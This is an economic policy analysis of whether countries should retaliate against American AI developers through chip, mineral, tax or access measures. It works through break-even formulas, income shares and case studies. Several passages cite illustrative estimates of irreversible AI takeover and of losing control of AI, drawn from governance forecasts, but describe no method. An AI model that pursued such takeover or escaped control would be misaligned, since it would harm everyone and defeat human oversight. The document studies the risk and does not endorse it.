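A pause in training can have little effect on capabilities. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In December, the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

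The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by about 2.5 days, so about 94 percent of it has no effect on them. Anthropic's other research and all of its competitors' work continue during the six weeks.

Amodei also proposed waiting periods, during which a developer could not use a new model to help build the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* how much these periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

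| Restraint | Projected delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| Same | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
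| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |

Both sources use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their similar results don't independently confirm each other. It still makes sense that a 14-day wait delays capabilities more than a six-week pause in training, because the wait applies to every new model and slows the research that produces the next one.

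A foreign measure can't impose a waiting period. But a chip shortage reduces the computing available for experiments as well as training, and it affects every developer that needs those chips. It should therefore delay capabilities by more than a single company's pause of the same length.

### Using the time

Extra time reduces risk only if people use it well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up, and adds that developers must wisely use the time they gain.

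A government that regulates its own AI developers can influence how they use their computing power. Under one AI Futures Project proposal, American companies would have to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to serving customers and 25 percent to safety research that they publish. That would leave about 5 percent for improving capabilities. A Dutch or Korean export ban reduces a company's computing power, but the company still decides what to cut. A company that loses a tenth of its chips might cut safety research first to keep its next model on schedule.

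The timing of the delay also matters. The AI Futures Project would most like to slow the last stages before superintelligence, because more capable AI could then help with safety research. A steady limit on computing power causes most of its delay earlier, when models are less useful for that research. Export bans have the same weakness and are even harder to time.

Export controls on chipmaking machines have one advantage over a pause in training. Chips left unused during a pause become what the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder", because companies could use them all at once when the pause ends. If a chipmaker never gets a machine, the chips it would have made with that machine don't add to the stockpile.

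Very little is known about how much harm each month of delay prevents. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Strict American regulation lowers this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. These numbers are illustrative. Besides slowing development, the regulation in the example pushes companies towards safer designs and closer monitoring, so a foreign equipment ban that caused the same delay would presumably reduce the risk by less.

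### The formula and its thresholds

The value of lower risk is

R = (fall in probability) × (loss)

A measure is worth its net cost, meaning its cost after subtracting any other benefits, if the probability of the harm falls by at least

net cost / loss

Suppose a measure has a net cost of $1 billion and its only purpose is to prevent a cyberattack that would cost $50 billion. To break even, the measure would have to lower the probability of the attack by 2 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from a trade measure. If the attack initially had a 5 percent chance of happening, the measure would have to cut that chance by two fifths, to 3 percent.

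Now suppose the measure is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 18 million people. At $10 million per life, a value that US agencies commonly use, the loss is $180 trillion. The probability of the catastrophe has to fall by only 1/180,000, or about 0.0006 percentage points.

For the Dutch government, the threshold of 0.0006 points applies to a catastrophe that kills everyone in the Netherlands, which has a population of roughly 18 million. If the 18 million deaths were instead spread evenly over the world's population, about 40,000 would be Dutch, a loss of $400 billion. If the government counted only that loss, the risk would have to fall by 0.25 points. Using a lower value per life, as some governments do, raises the threshold further.

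If a measure affects both ordinary incidents and catastrophes, the catastrophes usually account for most of the sum. Suppose it lowers the chance of the $50 billion attack by half a percentage point and the chance of the $180 trillion catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point. The first change is worth $250 million and the second $1.8 billion, so the catastrophe makes up 88 percent of R even though its probability changes 500 times less. A government can learn something about cyberattacks from past losses, but it could not use any record to confirm a change of a thousandth of a point in the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

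If the $180 trillion catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening and a year of well-used delay would halve that chance, each day of delay lowers it by about 0.0014 percentage points. Two and a half days, the middle of the 2 to 3 day range, would lower it by about 0.0034 points, making R about $6 billion. That is well above a net cost of $1 billion. But if developers use the time only a tenth as well, R falls to about $600 million and the measure loses money. Both assumptions about how well developers use the time are guesses, and experts could reasonably defend either.

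### How much risk reduction is worth buying

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. He found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. For a retaliating country, delay can therefore cause deaths as well as prevent them. If a slowdown holds up a medical advance and 100 people in the country die as a result, the loss is $1 billion at $10 million per life, equal to the cost of the measure in the examples.

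In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and considers how much to spend on making it safer. Jones uses the same value of $10 million per life, which makes avoiding a 1 percent chance of death worth $100,000 per person, more than the US GDP per person of about $85,000. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

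In the model, a society divides its income between consumption and safety. It spends the best amount when

safety spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption and is about 180 for an average American. With values Jones considers cautious (an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent), the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

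The fuller calculation assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, half of which spending could remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent. Jones also ran the model with many values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. The best level averaged a little over 8 percent of GDP, but Gilson (2026) reports that it was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. These calculations leave out the welfare of future generations, and including it would raise the figures.

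The percentages in the March 2025 draft look too high, though. Jones values removing the avoidable half of the risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158 percent. This is probably because the model works in ten-year periods but measures the value of life in single years. With this corrected, the first dollar of spending buys about 40 cents' worth of safety in the main case, so the optimal spending is zero.

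The result depends heavily on the initial risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the first dollar buys about $2 worth of safety, and spending a lot makes sense again. The general case for buying much more safety still holds for anyone who accepts those researchers' estimates, but at 1 percent it is weaker than the draft suggests.

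Retaliation is only one way to reduce AI risk, and probably not the most effective. A government with $1 billion to spend on reducing that risk should also consider how much the money would achieve in safety research, defences against cyberattacks or preparation for pandemics. These don't provoke counter-escalation or depend on how a foreign company reacts to a shortage.

### Objections and replies

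Slowing American developers may simply let others catch up. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year. It thinks China is only four to eight months behind, but expects Chinese progress to slow as well, because Chinese companies learn from American models and use American algorithms. A one-month delay would therefore leave American developers ahead, but a measure that continued for years might not, especially if it withheld tools that China can't buy anyway.

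Retaliation could also make a later international slowdown harder. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could restrain AI more easily while a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, because inspectors can track what those factories produce. If a ban pushes the United States to develop its own lithography machines, and other countries follow, the supply chain will spread out and become harder to monitor. The country that imposed the ban would have gained a few weeks by weakening a tool that might have gained years. A short ban, or one limited to finished chips, gives other countries less reason to build their own machines.

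Rivalry can reduce safety efforts too. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes how governments and companies cite the race with foreign competitors to argue for removing safety rules. Abiri considers the argument mistaken, partly because leads don't last long. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. But officials may act on the argument anyway, and a foreign attempt to hold back American companies would give them another reason to.

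Jones describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer may think that its rivals will continue regardless and that it may be safer than they are, so it keeps going even though everyone might be better off going slower. A shortage that affects all developers equally avoids part of this problem, because none of them has to slow down alone. A ban on sales to one country doesn't have this advantage, because that country's companies then have to catch up.

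In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four ways the world might handle advanced AI. They rated the risk of losing control of AI as high in a lightly regulated world much like today's, and medium in one where countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage. However, they rated the risk of war as medium in the first scenario and high in the second. Withholding chipmaking equipment is much milder than sabotage, so the ratings are only a rough guide to its effects, but they illustrate how a measure can reduce one catastrophic risk and increase another.

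The retaliating country may also lose access to AI that protects it. Companies use frontier models to find and fix security flaws before criminals exploit them. If the country bans American models, or if the United States cuts off more of them in response, its banks and hospitals must use weaker ones while attackers abroad may still have the best. A one-point increase in the chance of the $50 billion attack would add $500 million in expected losses, twice what the country gained from the half-point reduction in the earlier example.

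A country can avoid much of this by restricting what developers need rather than what its own defenders use. Later models may also give attackers new abilities, so a slowdown gives defenders time to fix older flaws. The United States might still respond by blocking access, and that cost belongs in the estimate of counter-escalation.

Some critics will object that an estimate this uncertain can justify any measure. A government that wants to retaliate can claim that its measure lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.0006 points, and nobody can prove it wrong. Counting the welfare of all future generations would make the reduction needed to justify the measure even smaller.

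Shulman and Thornley address part of this concern. They argue that giving great weight to future generations goes too far as a guide for democratic governments, because it implies reducing existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. It also limits that spending, because the value of the lives at stake is large but finite.

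That limits the loss in the formula but not the probability people can claim. A more useful check is to require the same standard of evidence for harm as for benefit. If a vague argument is enough to show that a measure lowers the risk by 0.0006 points, an equally vague argument about an arms race is enough to show that it raises the risk by the same amount, which would double the net cost from $1 billion to $2 billion.

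### Why the sign matters more than the size

Most of these objections concern whether a measure lowers the risk at all. Suppose a measure will change the probability of the $180 trillion catastrophe by a fixed amount, but the government isn't sure in which direction. If q is the chance that the measure lowers the risk, then

expected R = (2q − 1) × (change in probability) × (loss)

When q is 50 percent, R is zero however large the loss or the change. The table shows how confident the government must be about the direction of the change for R to cover a net cost of $1 billion.

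| Change in probability, up or down | Value if the risk falls | Chance of lowering the risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 points | $1.8 billion | 78% |
| 0.01 points | $18 billion | 53% |
| 0.1 points | $180 billion | 50.3% |

As the change gets larger, the $1 billion cost becomes negligible and the required confidence falls toward 50 percent, but never below it. If the government's confidence is 45 percent, a larger change makes the measure worse. R is −$1.8 billion for a change of 0.01 points and −$18 billion for a change of 0.1 points.

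Research on whether a ban raises or lowers risk is therefore worth more than a better estimate of the loss. Evidence that a ban would mostly help a less careful developer can change the sign of R, while doubling the value of a life from $10 million to $20 million only doubles its size.

The likely sign of R varies by measure. A ban on importing American models barely slows their developers and removes defensive tools at home, so its R is probably negative. Withholding machines only from American factories delays some developers, but it also narrows their lead and encourages the United States to build its own supply, so R could be positive or negative. A shortage that affects all frontier developers about equally costs more but has a better chance of lowering the risk, especially if the retaliating country promises to end it in return for specific safety rules.

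Even people who want to slow AI development disagree about when a slowdown starts to help. Members of the AI Futures Project are confident that slowing sharply would be good once AI can fully automate software engineering. Some of them thought that doing so as of August 2026 was clearly good in expectation, while others thought it neutral or only weakly good. They were discussing regulation by the American government, which could direct the freed computing power towards safety and reverse course if China caught up. A retaliating country can do neither, so it should be less confident that its measure would lower the risk.

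## Valuing a larger share of the income from AI use

D, the last term in the break-even formula, is the extra income a country earns from running, adapting and using AI while its trade measure stays in place. It was 4 in the running example with side benefits. D is much easier to estimate than R because a government can get most of it from market data. It is also easy to exaggerate, because local suppliers can point to every contract they win, while the cost of weaker AI is spread thinly across all users.

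### Who earns the income now

AI income divides roughly into four layers: chips, the data centres that run them, models, and applications such as coding assistants. Chips earn by far the most. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 cents for every dollar of sales.

Model developers earn much less, although their sales are growing faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It also cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* notes that some of the developers' revenue goes straight to cloud companies.

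Nvidia's data centre sales run at more than twice what customers pay for generative AI. Cloud companies and investors cover the difference, buying chips for demand they expect later. According to DeLong (2026), in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, customers paid about $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while the chip build-out took about $100 billion.

Adding up the layers' revenues would count some money several times. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* summarises how the research firm Exponential View avoided this. When a customer pays $100 for the coding application Cursor, about $60 goes to a model developer, which spends about $30 on computing. The three companies together record $190 of revenue, but Cursor keeps $40, the developer $30 and the data centre $30.

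According to the same research, data centres received 82 percent of the income across the whole market in early 2026, models 11 percent and applications 7 percent. Two years earlier the shares were 89, 8 and 3 percent. The data centres' share is much higher than in the Cursor example, presumably because many customers rent computing directly and developers also pay for training.

Profits are harder to assign. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, calculated an average profit margin of 41 percent in the most profitable part of the AI supply chain and minus 59 percent for OpenAI and Anthropic. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) argued in May that developers were now capturing most of the new value, because Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38 to more than 70 percent. Both can be right, since that gross margin excludes the costs of training and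 research, which a country has to pay before it can profit from developing models.

### How much stays in the country

A local company's sales overstate what its country earns, because part of the money goes abroad for chips, computing or models. The table divides $100 of spending on an application in the same way as the Cursor example. It also assumes that 60 percent of the data centre's income pays for imported chips, the same share that chips make up of the cost of building a data centre.

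| What is local | Income that stays, per $100 spent |
|---|---|
| Data centre only | $12 |
| Application only | $40 |
| Application and data centre | $52 |
| Application, data centre and model | $82 |

Trade measures can change these amounts in several ways. A government can reserve part of the home market for local suppliers, through public purchasing or by making foreign services harder to buy. It can require foreign companies to process data inside the country. This lets the companies keep selling their models there, but the country gains only the data centre's $12. Or it can tax foreign AI services, which raises money and may lead some customers to choose local ones instead.

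### The formula and the quality threshold

For a measure that moves sales to local suppliers, the sum is

D = (market size × shift in share × domestic value added) − users' loss

Suppose a country spends $40 billion a year on AI, and a measure moves 10 percentage points of that market from foreign to local suppliers. If half of local sales is domestic value added, the country gains $2 billion a year.

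Now suppose that AI adds $60 billion a year to the country's output, and that under the measure it delivers 5 percent less because local substitutes are weaker. Users lose $3 billion, so D is minus $1 billion. The measure breaks even when the quality loss is

$2 billion / $60 billion = 3.3 percent

That gap is small for a field that moves this fast. If better models doubled AI's contribution to output every year, a country whose AI was three weeks behind would already be past the threshold.

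The example assumes that the measure weakens AI for everyone, as a hosting rule might if foreign developers responded by withholding their newest models. A rule requiring only government offices to buy local AI affects far fewer users. If only the tenth of the market that switches gets weaker AI, the affected output is $6 billion, a 5 percent quality loss costs $0.3 billion, and the measure breaks even at a 33 percent quality loss. Anyone using this formula should therefore establish how many users the measure affects before debating the quality of local models.

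Two corrections usually lower the threshold. First, most of the engineers and capital in local AI companies would have earned something elsewhere. If they would have earned 70 percent as much, the real gain is $0.6 billion and the market-wide threshold is 1 percent. Second, local services may cost more. If the $4 billion of sales that moves to local companies costs 10 percent more to provide, users lose another $0.4 billion, and this correction alone lowers the threshold from 3.3 to 2.7 percent.

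How much AI adds to output is the least certain input. Surveys that ask how much people would need to be paid to give up AI provide a rough check. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the benefit to American consumers, beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year. This is large compared with the whole industry's revenue, so it is plausible that AI is worth more to users than they pay for it.

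### China's steer away from Nvidia

China has gone further than any other country in reserving its market for local AI chips. In September 2025 its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Days earlier, its competition regulator had found that Nvidia broke Chinese law in connection with its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that restricting access to a market in this way can be as effective as withholding technology. Regulators can steer companies towards local suppliers without publishing a ban, and can present an antitrust case as ordinary enforcement.

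In May 2026, a briefing published alongside The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* reported that Beijing's own restrictions were still limiting sales in China of Nvidia's H200 chips, which the United States had begun to license. Nvidia's forecast for the following winter assumes no revenue from data centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

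As pressure on the United States, this achieved little. Nvidia's total revenue more than doubled in a year, because other customers wanted the chips.

The income gained at home is harder to judge. CEPA says American export controls had already cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 percent, so only the remaining half can be attributed to China's own limits. Half of the Chinese AI market, which CEPA estimates at $46.5 billion, would be about $23 billion a year. That is an upper limit, since the estimate probably covers more than chips. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, reported a 4,300 percent rise in revenue, but from a tiny base and before the September order.

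Chinese chipmakers must also be able to fill the gap. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* estimates that in 2027 China could make enough logic dies, the parts of chips that do the calculating, for 1.2 million to 6 million of Huawei's Ascend chips. The number depends on how many dies are faulty and how much factory capacity goes to AI. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory may mean fewer finished chips.

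Multiplying the size of the market by the change in local share can overstate the gain when local suppliers already sell everything they can make. Suppose Chinese companies spend $10 billion on Nvidia chips and $10 billion on local ones, and local factories are full. If the government bans Nvidia chips, the local share rises from 50 to 100 percent, but local sales stay at $10 billion. Multiplying the old $20 billion market by the 50-point increase would count $10 billion of new sales that don't exist. It is safer to estimate the change in local sales directly.

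Meanwhile, users are worse off. Rhodium Group calculates that Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing. China has plenty of electricity, so it can tolerate this better than most countries. It loses more from the computing it goes without. On present figures, D is probably negative for China, and the case for the policy depends on what its chipmakers can do later.

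### Indonesia's nickel ore ban

The best-known recent attempt to bring processing home by restricting trade is Indonesia's ban on exports of raw nickel ore. Indonesia, the world's largest nickel producer, imposed the ban in 2014, relaxed it in 2017 and restored it in full in January 2020. Foreign steel and battery companies that wanted Indonesian nickel had to process the ore there.

According to the Indonesian government, the country's exports of nickel products rose from about $3 billion a year before the full ban to more than $30 billion in 2022. Some of the increase came from high world prices, which later fell by more than half as Indonesian supply flooded the market.

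Only part of the export revenue becomes income for Indonesia, though. Chinese companies own about three quarters of the country's refining capacity, so much of the profit goes to China, and the government gave many smelters long tax holidays. If 40 percent of an extra $27 billion in exports stayed in Indonesia, the gain would be about $11 billion, before subtracting what Indonesia would have earned by exporting the ore. Miners lost income because they had to sell to local smelters below the world price. Kee and Xie found that cheap metal at home also drew in less efficient companies. The smelters run largely on power from new coal plants, and mining has cleared forests and polluted rivers.

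The European Union challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, and a panel ruled against Indonesia in November 2022. Indonesia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019. The ruling therefore never took effect and the ban stayed in place. A country that loses such a case today may face retaliation, but it can put off a binding judgment indefinitely.

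Indonesia probably gained income on balance, though its air quality did not benefit. A country without frontier AI has less leverage. Smelters moved to Indonesia because they couldn't get enough ore elsewhere, whereas an AI company that dislikes a local hosting rule can leave that market and keep nearly all its other customers. A hosting rule is therefore more likely to work in a market the size of the EU than in one the size of Portugal.

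### Token taxes and the threat of tariffs

Developers measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, which are small units of text. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose research on a token tax, a surcharge that a government would collect when someone pays to use a model. A 10 percent tax would add 10 cents to $1 of tokens. They aim to protect public finances if AI displaces workers, and they don't present the tax as retaliation.

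A tax on AI use appeals to countries without AI developers because it depends on where the customer is. Greece, for example, could tax sales to customers there even if the AI company books its profits in a low-tax country or runs its models in foreign data centres. Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales between businesses, so that the tax discourages less investment in AI, and would also exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold.

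A tax on tokens is hard to collect because a developer can misreport how many it used, partly because the same sentence breaks into different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the count from their own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model. They acknowledge that only the inspections would work today. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines would avoid the tax because it buys no tokens.

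The tax also costs users about as much as it raises. Business Engineer reports that a 10 percent price cut leads customers to use 12 to 18 percent more tokens. Suppose a country spends $10 billion a year on foreign AI, and sellers pass on a 10 percent tax in full. If users respond to price rises as strongly as to cuts, they use 11 to 16 percent less. The government collects $840–890 million while users lose $920–940 million, so the country is $50–75 million worse off. As with a tariff, the country gains only if foreign sellers absorb part of the tax. If businesses are exempt and consumers account for a fifth of the spending, the tax raises less than $180 million.

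American tariffs could easily cost more than that. Irwin and colleagues recount how the United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to withdraw their digital services taxes, which fall on the revenue of large internet companies. After France introduced a 3 percent tax in 2019, the United States prepared duties of 25 percent on $1.3 billion of French goods, then suspended them. Canada withdrew its 3 percent tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. But Britain reached a trade deal with the United States that spring and kept its 2 percent tax.

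These threats belong in K as a form of counter-escalation, and even a modest chance of them outweighs a gain this small. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a coalition would be harder to intimidate, pointing out that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. That seems right, but privacy rules are an imperfect precedent because they didn't tax American companies.

In an interview with Reed (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment favored raising money through corporate income tax. Such a tax would fall mostly on domestic companies that profit from using AI, and it wouldn't raise the price of each use. But it would be a poor way to tax foreign developers, for the reason Irwin and colleagues give.

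### The infant-industry test

Governments often accept that protection costs money at first but argue that young industries need time to learn. Economists judge this argument by asking whether the industry will eventually survive without protection, and whether its later gains, after discounting, will repay the early losses. John Stuart Mill proposed the survival condition in the nineteenth century, and Charles Bastable added the repayment condition.

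In the earlier example, D was minus $1 billion a year. If protection lasts five years, the losses have a present value of $4.6 billion at a discount rate of 3 percent. If the local suppliers then become competitive and bring in an extra $2 billion a year for ten years, those gains are worth $14.7 billion today. The policy breaks even if the chance of success is 31 percent.

That assumes the government ends protection when the suppliers fail. If it instead keeps paying $1 billion a year for another ten years, the required chance of success rises to 54 percent. A fixed end date therefore matters about as much as picking the right companies. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht expects governments to miss that date, describing the failure of a national AI champion as extraordinarily slow because ministers who have funded one can always wait another year before admitting it didn't work.

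Protection also makes a trade measure less effective as retaliation. Suppliers that grew because the measure protected them will lobby against lifting it, so the other side has less reason to believe that a concession would end the dispute.

China's chip industry is the best evidence that the test can be met. According to Rhodium Group, China depended entirely on foreign memory chips in 2015. One Chinese company now has 13 percent of the world market for flash memory, which is used for storage, and another ships working memory that is two to three years behind the best. Sales by the five largest Chinese makers of chipmaking tools have recently grown by 36 percent a year, while the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China shrank by 3 percent a year. But foreign toolmakers still hold about three quarters of the Chinese market.

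These gains took a decade, a vast home market and heavy subsidies, including a state fund of $47.5 billion. American export controls also provided some protection. Most countries have none of this, and they would be trying to catch up in a layer where prices fall so fast that a supplier reaching last year's frontier could charge almost nothing for its product. Business Engineer reports that the price of a model as capable as the original GPT-4 has fallen from $30 per million tokens in 2023 to about 10 cents now.

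Applications look more promising because their share of AI income is rising and a new company can buy the best model instead of building one. But such a company needs foreign models, so a measure that restricts access to those models hurts the industry with the best chance of gaining a larger share of AI income.

### The top of the range

The most expensive way to win a share of AI income is to build a frontier developer. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a coalition of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to do this. He offers the figure as an informed guess of the right order of magnitude.

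| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including researchers hired from American companies | $65 billion |
| Rented computing and existing supercomputers, to start sooner | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity and power grids | $13 billion |
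| Foreign coding agents, until the project has its own | $3 billion |

In the June 2026 interview, Leicht expected the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, it is already near $600 billion.

The project would have to be extremely profitable to succeed as an investment. If the coalition spent $125 billion a year for four years and then earned profits for ten, it would need profits of about $61 billion a year to break even at a 3 percent discount rate. That is more than half of the combined *revenue* of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. Taking over the invented country's entire $40 billion market would bring in only about $33 billion of income, even with local applications and data centres. Leicht replies that the governments would own shares in a valuable company, and that commercial logic matters less if the alternative is depending on the United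 States for something vital.

Leicht also rejects the usual cheaper plan of backing a fast follower, a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if the United States cut off access to its best models, a follower could no longer see or copy them, and second-best AI wouldn't protect the country backing it. If access stayed open, importing AI would be cheaper.

This leaves out intermediate cases, such as the June 2026 cutoff, which lasted nineteen days. A decent local model would have been worth having during an interruption like that. *Import Imperatives* recommends keeping a developer such as France's Mistral as a shared European fallback. A government should count the fallback's insurance value under access, V, and not again as income in D.

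The project also needs American chips. Leicht would protect that supply by threatening to withhold the coalition's pooled chokepoints, but the coalition could then no longer use them to bargain over anything else.

### Importing AI and selling what stays scarce

Leicht doubts that governments will pay for such a project, and for now he prefers that they import frontier AI on better terms. Weaker AI would hurt exporters and also government offices, which may be unable to keep up with the number of applications, complaints and lawsuits that other people produce with AI. In the formula's terms, he expects the users' loss to be large and to grow as competition speeds up.

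*Import Imperatives* matches the terms of an import deal to the risk:

- Sellers may raise prices. Buyers can limit this by keeping their software able to switch between models.
- Sellers may run short of computing and serve their own country first. Nobody can stockpile AI services, so buyers need suppliers with data centres in several places.
- A foreign government may cut off access altogether. No contract fully prevents this, but a country can run its most sensitive systems in secure data centres at home and keep a fallback model.

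Leicht proposes that governments negotiate these terms for the whole economy, since a standard subscription guarantees very little. Enforcement is the weak point, because a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June 2026, when the order came from the US government. Leicht accepts that importers need leverage of their own.

He looks for that leverage in whatever stays scarce when AI is plentiful. An AI system may propose a new drug, but someone still has to test it on patients and build the factory that makes it. Economists call these complements to AI, because cheaper AI makes them more valuable. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) suggest similar openings for smaller economies, including applications, adapted models and specialised data.

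A country can gain as much from industries that complement AI as from protecting local AI suppliers, without making anyone's AI worse. Suppose the country in the earlier example has drug and machinery companies with value added of $30 billion a year. If good AI raises that by 7 percent, the gain is $2.1 billion, slightly more than the $2 billion from moving a tenth of the AI market to local suppliers. A measure that weakened the country's AI would also put that gain at risk.

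Leicht concedes that the strategy has its own risk, because the United States would still have more leverage than its partners and a reason to build its own factories and cut them out. Drug trials and precision machinery are safer choices than data centres, which an American company can build almost anywhere with cheap power.

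## Three worked assessments and the assumptions that decide them

Under the central assumptions, none of the four measures in these three assessments is worth its cost. The tax on AI services comes closest, and slowing lithography deliveries does worst.

| Measure | Break-even probability | Estimated chance of a concession | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China restores its mineral ban | 33% | 15% | −$2.5 billion |
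| The EU slows lithography deliveries | 83% | 20% | −€7.6 billion |
| The EU taxes American AI services | 17% | 10% | −€0.6 billion |
| The EU limits American AI services | 30% | 10% | −€2.3 billion |

Each assessment uses the break-even probability (K − S) / (V − S), where S = D + R − C. V covers only the time the control would have lasted without retaliation, so the formula has no separate term for a control that would have ended anyway. A break-even probability above 100 percent means the measure would lose money even if success were certain.

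In the tables, "sourced" values are published figures or simple arithmetic on them. All other values, which are the majority, are assumed. The last column gives the break-even probability when one assumption is set to its low or high value and the others stay at their central values.

### China restores its mineral ban

This assessment takes China's point of view and measures costs and benefits in billions of dollars. It assumes that China resumes its paused ban on gallium, germanium and antimony in response to the November 2026 rule on remote computing.

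The earlier estimate, based on the Institute for Progress forecast of rented computing, was that access in 2027 would be worth about $28 billion if the rule stopped all renting abroad. If the rule stops half of that renting, restoring access for a year is worth about $14 billion.

That estimate assumed that Chinese companies could replace 30 percent of the lost computing, which may be too high. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since the US government allowed their sale. Black-market prices are also rising. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips costs $2.8 million.

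The ban would directly cost China very little, perhaps 0.1 a year in lost profit and 0.5 in lost leverage. The main cost is the risk to the trade truce. *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (Alaska Native News, 2026) reports that the two governments are negotiating an extension beyond January and that Washington has announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. People familiar with the plans told The Straits Times that the new tariffs would not push the overall rate above the level agreed with China. China could lose that limit if the truce collapsed.

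Suppose the first American response would cost China 10, and each round has an even chance of leading to another that costs twice as much. Each round then adds 10 to the expected cost, and four rounds add up to 40. A 10 percent chance of that adds 4 to K, which makes K 4.5 in total. The break-even probability is

(4.5 + 0.1) / (14 + 0.1) = 33 percent

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Basis | Break-even at low / high |
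|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing, millions of H100-equivalents | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 | Sourced | 61% / 22% |
| Value of access: output as a multiple of rent | 1.2 | 2 | 3 | Assumed | 135% / 18% |
| Substitution: share of lost computing that China replaces | 0% | 30% | 70% | Assumed | 28% / 42% |
| Duration of the rule without retaliation | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years | Assumed | 65% / 16% |
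| Counter-escalation: chance that the ban ends the truce | 2% | 10% | 25% | Assumed | 10% / 75% |
| Effect on risk (R) | −1 | 0 | 1 | Assumed | 37% / 27% |
| Lost leverage | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | Assumed | 30% / 43% |
| Lost mineral profits a year | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Assumed | 32% / 34% |

In the three-year case, Chinese chips reduce the annual loss by a third each year. The quality of Chinese AI has no separate row because it affects the result through the value of the computing. Coalition size matters mainly because other countries can pass Chinese minerals on to American buyers, which lowers the chance of a concession.

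Fifteen percent seems a reasonable estimate of that chance, with a range from 5 to 30. The rule is new, and China got another new rule suspended in 2025 by using rare earths as leverage. But a gallium and germanium cutoff would cost the United States only about $5 billion a year, even if China cut off every country. China also has trouble stopping resale because its commerce ministry lacks qualified staff to check who uses the minerals, according to Rhodium Group.

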